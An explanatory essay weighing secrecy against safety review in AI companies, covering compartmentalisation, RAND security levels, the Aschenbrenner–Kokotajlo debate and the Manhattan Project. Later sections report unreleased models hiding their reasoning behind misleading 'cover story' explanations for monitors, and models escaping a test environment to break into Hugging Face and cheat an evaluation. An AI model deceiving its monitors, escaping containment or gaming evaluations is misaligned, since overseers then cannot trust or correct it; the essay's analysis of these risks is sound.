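# Secrecy, Safety Discipline and Internal Review in AI Development

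## What secrecy and safety discipline each require

Companies that build advanced AI systems keep much of their work secret from competitors, foreign governments and sometimes their own employees. A leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, and a thief can copy the model like any other file. The same companies depend on employees and outside experts to notice when a model behaves dangerously or a safeguard fails, which they cannot do if the company hides the relevant work from them.

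Secrecy here means rules about who may know what. Safety discipline means the habits by which an organisation looks for hazards, records them, shows them to people who did not do the work, and acts on the result. One document can easily cover both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the safety policies that AI companies publish, quotes one company's promise of "internal compartmentalization", meaning tighter control over who can reach its training environments, code and model parameters. This secrecy measure may well belong in a safety policy, but it is a different activity from looking for hazards.

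### Need-to-know and compartments

Most of the vocabulary of secrecy comes from military and intelligence work. Need-to-know is the rule that a person sees sensitive information only if their own job requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. A clearance is a government's judgement that it can trust someone with secrets in general, and need-to-know adds a further test for each particular secret. The US Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), which covers programmes with extra protection, defines the test as whether the recipient requires specific classified information for a lawful and authorised government function. One of the official definitions collected in *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves the decision to an authorised holder of the information. The person who wants the information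 therefore does not decide, and someone who has never heard of it cannot ask for it.

A compartment is a body of information open only to a named list of people. Adding someone to the list is called "reading in" or, officially, "indoctrination", the term used in the US government's *Glossary Handbook*. Under the DoD manual, someone already inside the programme requests access for the newcomer and writes the justification. One form of justification tests the newcomer's usefulness to the programme by describing their unique skills, what the programme would gain, and why nobody else can fill the position. The manual makes separate arrangements for inspectors and for Congress, but a sceptic elsewhere in the department who only suspects a mistake would probably have to find an insider willing to make the case. Where two compartments share a building and some staff belong to only one of them, the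 manual requires separate rooms.

Compartments protect against spies, careless talk and stolen accounts. The fullest treatment for AI is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US policy research organisation. They describe five levels of protection, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. If a foreign state plants an employee in the company, they argue, strict compartments confine that employee to one area of knowledge. The twenty experts they consulted worried about staff giving things away at parties, in conference talks and on the phone at least as much as they worried about hacking. An intruder who gets into one person's account sees what that person can see, so restricting each account limits what the intruder can see. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*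 gives a 2023 example, in which a breach of the internal messaging system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, exposed design details of its AI systems. Access restrictions now have to cover software too, because a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase can show a compartment's contents to an engineer who isn't allowed to see them.

The burden of secrecy rises with each of the five levels. At the second level, teams avoid sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. The third level adds formal lists, codewords and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly challenging in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

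Secrecy also differs by whom it keeps information from. Outward secrecy keeps information from rivals, thieves and the public, and the dispute over closed AI development is mostly about this kind. Sideways secrecy keeps information from other teams within the same organisation. Upward secrecy keeps information from the people who are supposed to be in charge, such as senior management, the board or a regulator. Hardly anyone creates upward secrecy on purpose. It can arise because need-to-know rules apply regardless of rank and so can exclude even a director, or because each layer of management leaves out a little more of the bad news when it summarises.

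How much a company publishes is independent of how much it shares internally. It can publish nothing and let every engineer read everything, or publish a great deal and still keep a failed test from its board. Calling an organisation "secretive" is therefore not very informative. One has to ask what a given restriction covers, whom it shuts out, what it protects, and whether anyone shut out could have done something useful with the information.

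### What safety discipline consists of

When an engineer suspects that a monitoring tool misses certain kinds of misbehaviour, safety discipline begins with writing the suspicion down where others will find it, before anything has gone wrong. Someone else then checks it. Internal review is examination by people in the organisation but outside the team responsible. It can be stronger or weaker, because a reviewer outside the team may still answer to the same vice-president and work to the same launch date. A reviewer is independent if their pay, promotion and reporting line do not depend on the team under review.

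When something goes wrong, staff report it, including their own mistakes. A named person can stop the work, for instance by halting a training run or a release, without first having to convince others that the danger is real. The organisation also studies near misses, events that did no harm only because of luck, about as seriously as accidents, because they provide much of the same information without the harm.

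Safety discipline depends on information reaching people other than whoever first had it. For example, others can't learn about hazards from a log that only its author can open.

Secrecy and safety discipline share some words, which causes confusion. In the DoD manual, an "incident" is any time staff did not fully follow security rules, whereas a safety engineer uses the word for an event that hurt somebody or could have. An "inquiry" in the manual establishes whether classified information went missing or reached unauthorised people, and inspectors rate each site on how well it has carried out the security requirements. An organisation can therefore have many inspections, ratings, incident reports and follow-ups that all deal only with leaks.

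### Four kinds of information in an AI company

How much a leak would hurt, and how much a reviewer would help, depends on what the information is.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give companies a reason to deploy carefully. A company also cannot recall stolen weights. Keeping the weights secret hinders review very little, provided that reviewers can still use the model. Most testers only need to run the model, question it and sometimes modify it, all of which they can do on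 the company's own machines.

Algorithmic secrets are knowledge of how to build or train a model more efficiently, including its architecture, or internal design. These secrets can be tiny, and participants in the RAND workshop observed that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A stolen method does not give the thief a working model immediately, as stolen weights do, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each later model much more usable. The damage also depends on who the thief is, because using a stolen method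 takes computing power, data and engineers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed intrusions and insider threats among the ways Chinese companies could obtain such secrets, but also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to review than weights. Sometimes the method itself is the hazard, for example because it rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, and only someone who knows the method can foresee the problem. But a reviewer who has understood an idea will still know it after the review, and logs and locked servers can't track or prevent that.

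Test results record what a model did when people tried to make it misbehave or measured what it could do. A leaked summary might embarrass the company and show rivals how far it has got, but the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard would show others how to defeat it again. Reviewers need test results because a manager, board or regulator who has to approve a release has little other evidence, and they need the method because a score means little without it. These parts can be separated fairly well, so a company can show its board or an outside assessor the finding and the method while restricting the working attack to a few people.

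Incident records describe what went wrong, who noticed and what fixed it. A leaked record may show attackers a vulnerability that is still open, provide evidence for a lawsuit, or incidentally reveal design details. Part of that danger fades once the company fixes the vulnerability. The lessons stay useful for longer, often to people far from the original team who run a similar system. These people are also the least likely to ask for the record, because they do not know that anything happened.

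### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that do not

Some measures serve both secrecy and safety. If a company logs every time someone opens or copies the weights, the same log can help an investigator find a thief and an engineer work out how an untested version got into use. Two-person approval also serves both purposes. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course, that once two people hold separate keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. Their examples were bank deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include two-person access at their fourth level, along with compulsory holidays and job rotation. These expose irregularities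 while the usual operator is away, and a stand-in may notice an unsafe shortcut as readily as a fraud.

Even need-to-know has a safety argument behind it. In 1974, Saltzer gave the military need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege, the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. He favored the principle because, among other reasons, it limits the damage from accidents and leaves an auditor fewer programs to examine. This is a good argument for restricting permission to change things, since an engineer who cannot alter a live system cannot break it by mistake. It is a much weaker argument for restricting permission to read, because reading a design rarely breaks anything, and each reader removed is one fewer person who might spot an error.

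Secrecy and safety discipline conflict most plainly in incident reports. Suppose a training run goes wrong because of a quirk in an unpublished method. A report that would help another team avoid the same fault has to describe the method. Redacting the confidential details before release might leave only the statement that a configuration problem occurred, which helps nobody. The company can give the other team access to the confidential details, describe the hazard without the mechanism, or give the full account to a small reviewing group. Each option either exposes more confidential information or makes the report less useful. Nuclear organisations have faced this kind of conflict often enough to need written guidance on it.

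At RAND's stricter levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list copies of data that expire or destroy themselves, whereas an accident investigator would want everything kept. Another measure they list is "canary traps", deliberate misinformation that helps to identify a leaker, which is worrying when colleagues make safety decisions from the same documents. Yet their second level includes protection for whistleblowers, so a security programme need not treat everyone who passes on bad news as a leaker.

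### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced a version of this problem in the nineteenth century, and their answer separates what must stay secret from what people ought to examine. A cipher is a method of scrambling messages, and its key is the particular setting the correspondents agree on. Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883, set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on keeping its tables, codebooks and devices secret, so that they could fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs's principle, as it is now known, is that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

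One of his reasons was practical. Even if everyone was honest, he wrote, a secret system held by too many people could be lost in any battle one of them fought in. He would have abandoned the French army's code dictionary for that reason alone.

The other reason was that ciphers need to be checked. Kerckhoffs was astonished that professors recommended ciphers which a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and he blamed this partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry one Sunday while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked his son, a staff officer, to try to read the dispatch without it, and the son succeeded within a few hours. The ministry had learned by accident that its cipher was weak. Kerckhoffs wanted methods that military schools could teach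 openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked, and he thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes in using them.

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers under the name "open design". If protection depends on keys and passwords, many reviewers can examine the mechanism without compromising it. They noted that some people used to military security agreed that a mechanism should not rely on an attacker's ignorance, but would still have kept its design secret because secrecy makes an attack more expensive and raises the attacker's risk of detection. The two positions are compatible as long as competent critics have examined the design before it becomes secret.

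The principle applies only partly to AI. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe draw attention to the often forgotten third requirement, that correspondents must be able to change the key at will. An AI company can change its passwords and access keys, so it can let reviewers examine the system that guards its weights. The weights themselves don't meet the requirement, because a stolen copy will keep working even if the company trains a new model.

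## The dispute over developing advanced AI behind closed doors

Some people who fear a catastrophic AI accident think the most advanced work should be done in secret, with few people informed and little published. Others with the same fear think secrecy would make such an accident more likely. Both sides are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work.

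### The case for lockdown

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), one of the earlier texts in favour of secrecy, treats it as one of several things a project would need before anyone could trust it to build AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the essay in 2017, and MIRI published it in 2022. A 2017 MIRI summary, which a colleague quotes in the discussion below the essay, lists the marks of an "operationally adequate" project. Two are forms of secrecy: strong operational security, which keeps spies and thieves out, and research closure, which stops the project from publishing its results. The others are trustworthy command, commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources, and a heavy emphasis on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers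 intend.

Safety work takes time, so a careful project needs a big enough lead over its rivals to absorb the delay. On this view, secrecy helps it keep that lead. If the people in command would use the time gained for something other than safety, secrecy has no benefit and shuts out people who might have objected. This is presumably why the same list includes trustworthy command. MIRI wrote in 2017 that it did not believe any existing project met all the conditions.

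Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument on national-security grounds in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He most feared that China would steal a model that could do AI research by itself. China could then automate its own research and catch up even from far behind, and the United States would have to race. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but that one or two months would leave none. He also argued that developers should build and test dangerous systems on computers with no outside connection, because the isolation that keeps out intruders can also help contain a misbehaving model.

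In 2024 he considered protecting algorithmic secrets more urgent than protecting model weights, because companies were already inventing the methods that later models would use. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, so keeping secrets well for a few years could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times more computing power. Yet he wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or internal barriers. He thought that probably only dozens of people needed the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, and that a company could vet, separate and closely monitor that many. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation.

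Under Aschenbrenner's full programme, research staff would work in SCIFs, which are rooms built to government standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence. They would accept constant monitoring, have less freedom to leave, and need several people's approval to run any code. Aschenbrenner considers the objection that this would slow American companies down. He argues that a 10% slowdown may hurt one company if its competitors don't share it, but that the country is better off with 90% of its pace and its secrets intact than with full pace and everything stolen. That seems right if the slowdown really is about 10%, but he offers the figure as an illustration, and rigid siloing might slow work a good deal more. He also considers only lost speed, and leaves out mistakes that nobody catches because too few people are looking.

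*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to describing AI as a contest between nations, arguing that this makes a dangerous contest more likely. If so, using the contest to justify a lockdown would help to bring it about.

RAND's work is more neutral than its place in this debate suggests, because it describes what a lockdown would take but doesn't argue for one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a company would need to stop attackers of increasing strength. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most professional hackers who aren't making a special effort, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. At level 4 a company can probably resist most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and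 requires only that a company could "plausibly" claim to stop most of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the levels to algorithmic secrets, expressly decline to judge which secrets deserve protection.

### Company security since 2024

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, wrote that most companies were between levels 2 and 3 early that year. He called this an informed guess. He thought companies needed level 5, which might take five years of research and perhaps a third of an AI company's budget, though he had no careful estimate of the cost. If only one company paid for this, it would fall behind the others. He didn't expect a stolen model's safeguards to help much, since his own group had spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model anyone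 could download.

By July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many developers already had the measures in levels 1 and 2, and that the leading ones could start on level 3 immediately. They did not rate any company by name. Levels 4 and 5 still required shielded buildings and thoroughly vetted staff, which take years to arrange and might require government help. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about forty people from across the industry who want to give American companies the option of level 5 within three years. People were still drafting the requirements for level 5 in 2026, when a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out, two years after the RAND report.

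Two of Aschenbrenner's claims now look dated. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that AI companies now compartmentalise some information. He also doubts that their secret methods are worth much, because models with downloadable weights aren't far behind closed ones even though their developers had less computing power and worse data. But he adds that many of these models probably learned from the outputs of closed models, so the small gap in performance may hide a larger gap in method.

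*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025) agrees that companies are a long way from withstanding a determined state, but argues that getting there would slow safety research a lot, along with everything else. RAND's own worked example illustrates how. A fictional company has a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power, and Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the recipe's owners give her a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a sanitised description and sends it through a monitored channel. By level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through administrators who may not see the technical content.

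Each step makes theft harder. But suppose the recipe goes wrong with a certain kind of data, and only a data specialist would recognise the problem. Dr. Chen could have found it in the chat channel. At level 3 she has to rely on a description from people who don't know there is a problem. The monitoring also raises an alarm when it detects a pattern of requests to several compartments, which could come from a spy or from a safety researcher who suspected that two teams' work interacted badly. Of the twenty experts RAND consulted, one had expertise in AI safety and one in AI research, and most of the rest came from various branches of security. They disagreed sharply about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity, though hardly anyone denied that the loss was large.

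### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would intensify the AI race and favour whoever cut corners. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), which also appeared on the site of his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

He starts from the premises that someone may well build AGI before 2030 and that the company that does so will hide it for months unless something prevents it. In April 2025 he estimated that companies usually announce a capability three to nine months after it first appears. He expected leaders to try to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. Hiding AGI would also be easier than hiding earlier secret projects, since AI systems would do much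 of the research and fewer people would have to know. Past releases mostly fit this pattern. Shlegeris reports that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for about ten.

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people working on whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak information. In one of his examples, staff propose a redesign that would probably let them monitor the system's thoughts. The redesign would take time and money and make the system less powerful, and nobody is sure it would work. Because the system has behaved well so far, a small group in a hurry can easily persuade itself to skip the redesign.

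Aschenbrenner's proposal also involved dozens of people, but these were the people who need the details of a particular method. Kokotajlo was counting those who check the finished system, so the two groups need not be the same. But a company that shrinks the first group will find it hard to keep the second large, because checking a system properly often requires knowing how the company trained it.

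The next premise is that some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Kokotajlo separates these from ordinary failures, which developers can find and repair. A single concealed failure could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions. The outcome he considers most likely is a misaligned AGI that the small group in charge believes to be aligned. This premise looks stronger than it did in 2025. Sources quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) say that the two companies' most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written misleading "cover story" explanations for human monitors. A larger group might not have seen through these explanations, since many people can believe the same false account.

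Finally, Kokotajlo doubts that secrecy would protect the lead. He thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He cites the Manhattan Project, which kept its secrets from Congress better than from the Soviet Union. Much of his case depends on this point. He and Aschenbrenner both think Chinese intelligence can get into American AI companies, but Aschenbrenner concludes that the companies must fix their security, while Kokotajlo concludes that secrecy will mostly keep information from the public. If companies could reach level 4 or 5 security in time, secrecy would protect more of the lead than Kokotajlo expects, and his argument would have to depend on how small the group is.

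Kokotajlo wants companies to post the scores of their best internal systems once they pass some threshold, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He doesn't want them to publish the models' weights. They would also publish a safety case, an argued explanation of why they believe they aren't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it in public without permission. Kokotajlo reckons this would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the problem, though he is less sure of these particular policies than of the danger. California has since adopted a much milder measure. Shlegeris notes that under a state law called SB 53, companies report every three months to the state's emergency services office on the risks of models they use internally.

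### Whether openness would help rivals

The most substantial objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay concerned other American companies. China may have excellent spies, but one commenter doubted that American companies spy on each other nearly as well. Internal scores, access to models and talkative employees would show competitors which line of research was working, help them raise money, and let them train their own models on the leader's outputs.

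Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a single company to stay quiet, but that a rule for all companies would change the situation. The question would then be whether companies spend more on safety when their competitors are further behind. The commenter added that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, but that without a credible source, everyone else can dismiss it as hype, which makes a wider response harder to start.

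The objector sympathized with this but still had doubts. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way. Companies that spend heavily on guarding their secrets may also spend heavily on safety, in which case compulsory openness would hurt the more careful companies most. The objector also saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse.

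The seriousness of the objection depends on what the company reveals. Competitors can infer from a high score on a hard test that something works, and a loose remark about training may reveal what it is. A safety case gives away less because, as Kokotajlo says, arguments about why a model is safe don't help anyone race faster. Giving outsiders access to models raises a separate worry about misuse, especially of versions that lack the usual refusals. The commenters came fairly close to agreeing that monitoring looked feasible with ten thousand known researchers, a modest allowance for each, and people auditing perhaps one conversation in a thousand.

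### The danger of a small informed circle

Kokotajlo also argues that even if the AGI did exactly what it was told, the few people who controlled it could instruct it to help them take over the government. They might also take smaller steps that they found easier to justify. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions during development might fear prosecution and ask the AGI how to avoid it.

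*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help a small group seize a country. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The paper warns of systems built to be loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Secrecy makes all of these dangers worse, because people can't object to a capability they haven't heard of or look for a hidden loyalty in a system they don't know exists.

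Informing the government may not help either. Kokotajlo expects a company's leaders to bring in the president early and ask for help in keeping the technology from China. Once the president is helping to keep the secret, a whistleblower looks like a traitor. The president also lacks the expertise to judge the safety case and has a reason not to consult many people who have it.

One commenter thought openness would make little difference, because whoever decides an extremely powerful AI's goals holds the power whether or not the public is watching. The commenter added that no reliable way exists to combine the wishes of all humanity into one set of instructions, and that if the company tried to set up a democratic process, the government could take it over. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects transparency to distribute power by itself. Kokotajlo claims only that an extreme seizure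 of power becomes less likely when the rest of society knows what is happening.

If an AI system could assist a coup, each additional person allowed to give it orders is another person who might misuse it. Telling more people that the system exists, what it can do and who gives it orders carries much less of that risk, and it gives potential objectors the information they need.

### What insiders can see

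Employees of an AI company know some of what it is doing even when it compartmentalizes information. Shlegeris guessed that an outsider would have to see about two and a half months into the future to be as well informed, on matters useful for AI safety, as an employee of a leading company. The median answer of the staff he asked was close to his. He also thinks that a technical employee's knowledge is closer to the chief executive's than to that of a well-connected outside researcher like him.

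In his view, the most valuable private information is how companies train current models to behave, which problems come up and how staff deal with them. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and secret algorithms and architectures come last. If he is right, companies could protect much of their technical advantage without hiding what outside safety researchers most need. But he would like to know how companies combine safety training with the training that makes models more capable, and part of the answer is presumably a trade secret.

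Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink for a while because competition was pushing companies to release models quickly. He thought it might grow again if one company pulled far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. Some signs of this appeared in August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told the public that the model existed, so this was more a restriction on use than the concealment Kokotajlo fears, but outsiders still had to rely on the company's description of the model.

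By November the gap had widened. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release such models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and probably include the most worried people, so the report doesn't establish what most employees think.

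An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model protects the public from malicious customers, but the company's own staff and software still use it. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Mills attributes the break-in to unreleased models, so the damage reached another company even though no customer had access. Keeping a model internal also means that fewer independent people test it and report problems.

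### Leaks and detection: a worked example

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff a company makes when it changes how many people have access to a secret project. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the secret, and the project contains a flaw that each ordinary reader has a 1% chance of spotting. A reviewer appointed to look for flaws has a 20% chance of spotting it.

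If each person with access has a 0.999 chance of not leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The chance that someone spots the flaw is calculated the same way, using a 0.99 chance that each ordinary reader misses it and a 0.8 chance that each reviewer does. With twenty readers and ten reviewers, it is 1 − (0.99²⁰ × 0.8¹⁰), or about 91%.

| People with access | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that someone spots the flaw |
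|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary readers | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 ordinary readers | 63% | almost 100% |
| 20 ordinary readers and 10 reviewers | 3% | 91% |
| 242 ordinary readers | 22% | 91% |

On these numbers, a reviewer is as useful for finding flaws as about twenty-two ordinary readers, and adds no more leak risk than one of them. A company that limits access to twenty people and appoints nobody to check their work has therefore made a poor choice, since adding ten reviewers would have raised the leak risk by only one percentage point. Opening the project to everyone is also a poor choice if a leak would do serious harm. However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

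The formula is accurate only if people's mistakes are independent, but colleagues tend to share blind spots. Suppose everyone at the company misses the same three flaws in ten. A thousand employees will then find at most 70% of flaws, and the group of twenty with ten in-house reviewers will find 64%. If the ten reviewers come from outside and don't share the blind spot, the figure returns to about 91%. But outsiders can have the same blind spot. A model that writes convincing cover stories can fool everyone who relies on its written reasoning, wherever they work, so adding reviewers helps only if some use a different method.

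Leaks also differ in how much harm they do, but in the table's 63%, a careless remark at a party counts the same as a copy of the whole recipe. If the thousand people read only a safety summary, and leaking it does a twentieth of the harm, the expected harm is about the same as for the thirty people with full access. Readers of the summary see less, but if each has only a 0.1% chance of spotting the flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the thousand will find it, which is still far better than the chance for twenty insiders. The employees who spoke to Mills were also leaking, but they mostly disclosed their own alarm, which is embarrassing for the companies and of little use to a thief.

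The assumed 20% chance for each reviewer depends as much on access as on skill. If compartment rules limit reviewers to sanitised summaries and their chance falls to 2%, the combined chance drops from 91% to 33%. A board that only counted reviewers wouldn't notice the difference, because the company would still have ten people with that title.

Reviewers who spot a flaw may still fail to get it fixed. If a reviewer's warning changes the plan only three times in ten, a 91% detection rate yields a correction rate of about 27%. Twenty insiders who could each halt the work would correct 18%, which is not far below that. Several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared that they would put profit first. By contrast, Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that more senior employees are more worried,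 and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right, showing the evidence to more people inside the company wouldn't change much, because many of those with influence have already seen it.

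## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, allows a rough comparison of narrow and wide access to information. Its leaders strictly compartmentalised information at most sites but let scientists talk fairly freely at one. President Roosevelt's administration started the project in August 1942, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), and General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge in September. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, designed the weapons.

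### Groves's rule

Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that each person was to understand his own part in the total effort, "that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood*, 2025). Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission.

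Groves was thinking partly of how spies work. In another extract from the memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he warns that intelligence services learn a great deal by combining published fragments. He therefore tried to keep even harmless-looking items out of the press if they might draw attention to the project. Compartmentalization served the same purpose by limiting how much each worker could give away.

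Groves also believed that compartmentalization made people more productive by keeping them focused on their own tasks instead of their curiosity about other work. This could be true even if there were no spies, and scientists disliked it more than any other part of his case.

### The exception at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, thought that the laboratory couldn't work under compartmentalization. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official history, gives the scientists' reasons. Nobody could list the problems in advance, and physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve them together before the factories delivered enough material for a bomb. Many of the recruits had already worked in compartmented war research and were convinced that compartmentalization did harm. David Hawkins,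 who wrote the volume on the war years, had administered security for the laboratory's staff, so he knew the arrangements well but was hardly a neutral observer.

Groves and Oppenheimer agreed to give staff freedom inside the laboratory but place unusually harsh restrictions on their contact with the outside. Staff lived on a guarded military post. At first they could leave the area only on laboratory business or in an emergency, and from December 1943 censors read their mail. In exchange, Oppenheimer, not the Army, controlled how scientists shared information among themselves. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the policy he had worked out by June 1943, under which people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The second ground is unusual but sensible, because someone who doesn't know which facts are sensitive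 may give one away by accident.

The best-known part of the arrangement was a weekly colloquium at which scientists discussed the laboratory's work as a whole. Groves complained that people were talking too much about the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that the meetings raised morale, and they compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Hawkins and his co-authors concede that the colloquium was the hardest channel to justify on technical grounds and looked like the greatest security hazard, since anyone who attended regularly would get a fairly complete picture of the work. They defend it as a way to maintain a sense of common effort. Ben Diven, a Los Alamos physicist, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed there. The official account qualifies this, noting that speakers sometimes left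 out quantities or details of military value.

Oppenheimer could not extend this freedom to other sites. Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the project's Chicago laboratory, although Los Alamos needed this information. Edward Condon, a senior physicist who had come to help run Los Alamos, resigned over the policy in April 1943. According to *Here's your damned organization chart*, he told Oppenheimer that it meant trying to do a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

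Groves did allow outside review. That spring he sent a committee of scientists and engineers to Los Alamos. They attended the planning conferences, approved Oppenheimer's security policy, recommended starting weapon engineering sooner, and pointed out that the laboratory needed a way to exchange information with the rest of the project. Expert review remained part of secret American nuclear weapons work after the war.

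### Whether compartments delayed the bomb

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, argued after the war that compartmentalization, which kept scientists on the project from talking to each other, had delayed the bomb. He did not object to secrecy in general, and in 1939 he had urged other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions.

The official history contains a good deal of evidence that supports him. In summer 1943 Los Alamos needed to know when it would receive uranium and plutonium, but the estimates it was given were vague and contradictory. Its governing board said scheduling was impossible and predicted unnecessary delays from "this kind of blind operation". Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November. The situation improved somewhat the following spring, mainly because material had started to arrive.

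In his talk *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos during the war, describes a group of soldiers with engineering ability who ran punched-card machines there. They were calculating how the bomb would explode, but nobody had told them so, and they finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then obtained special permission for Feynman to tell them what the calculations were for. The group started inventing better methods, worked at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in three months.

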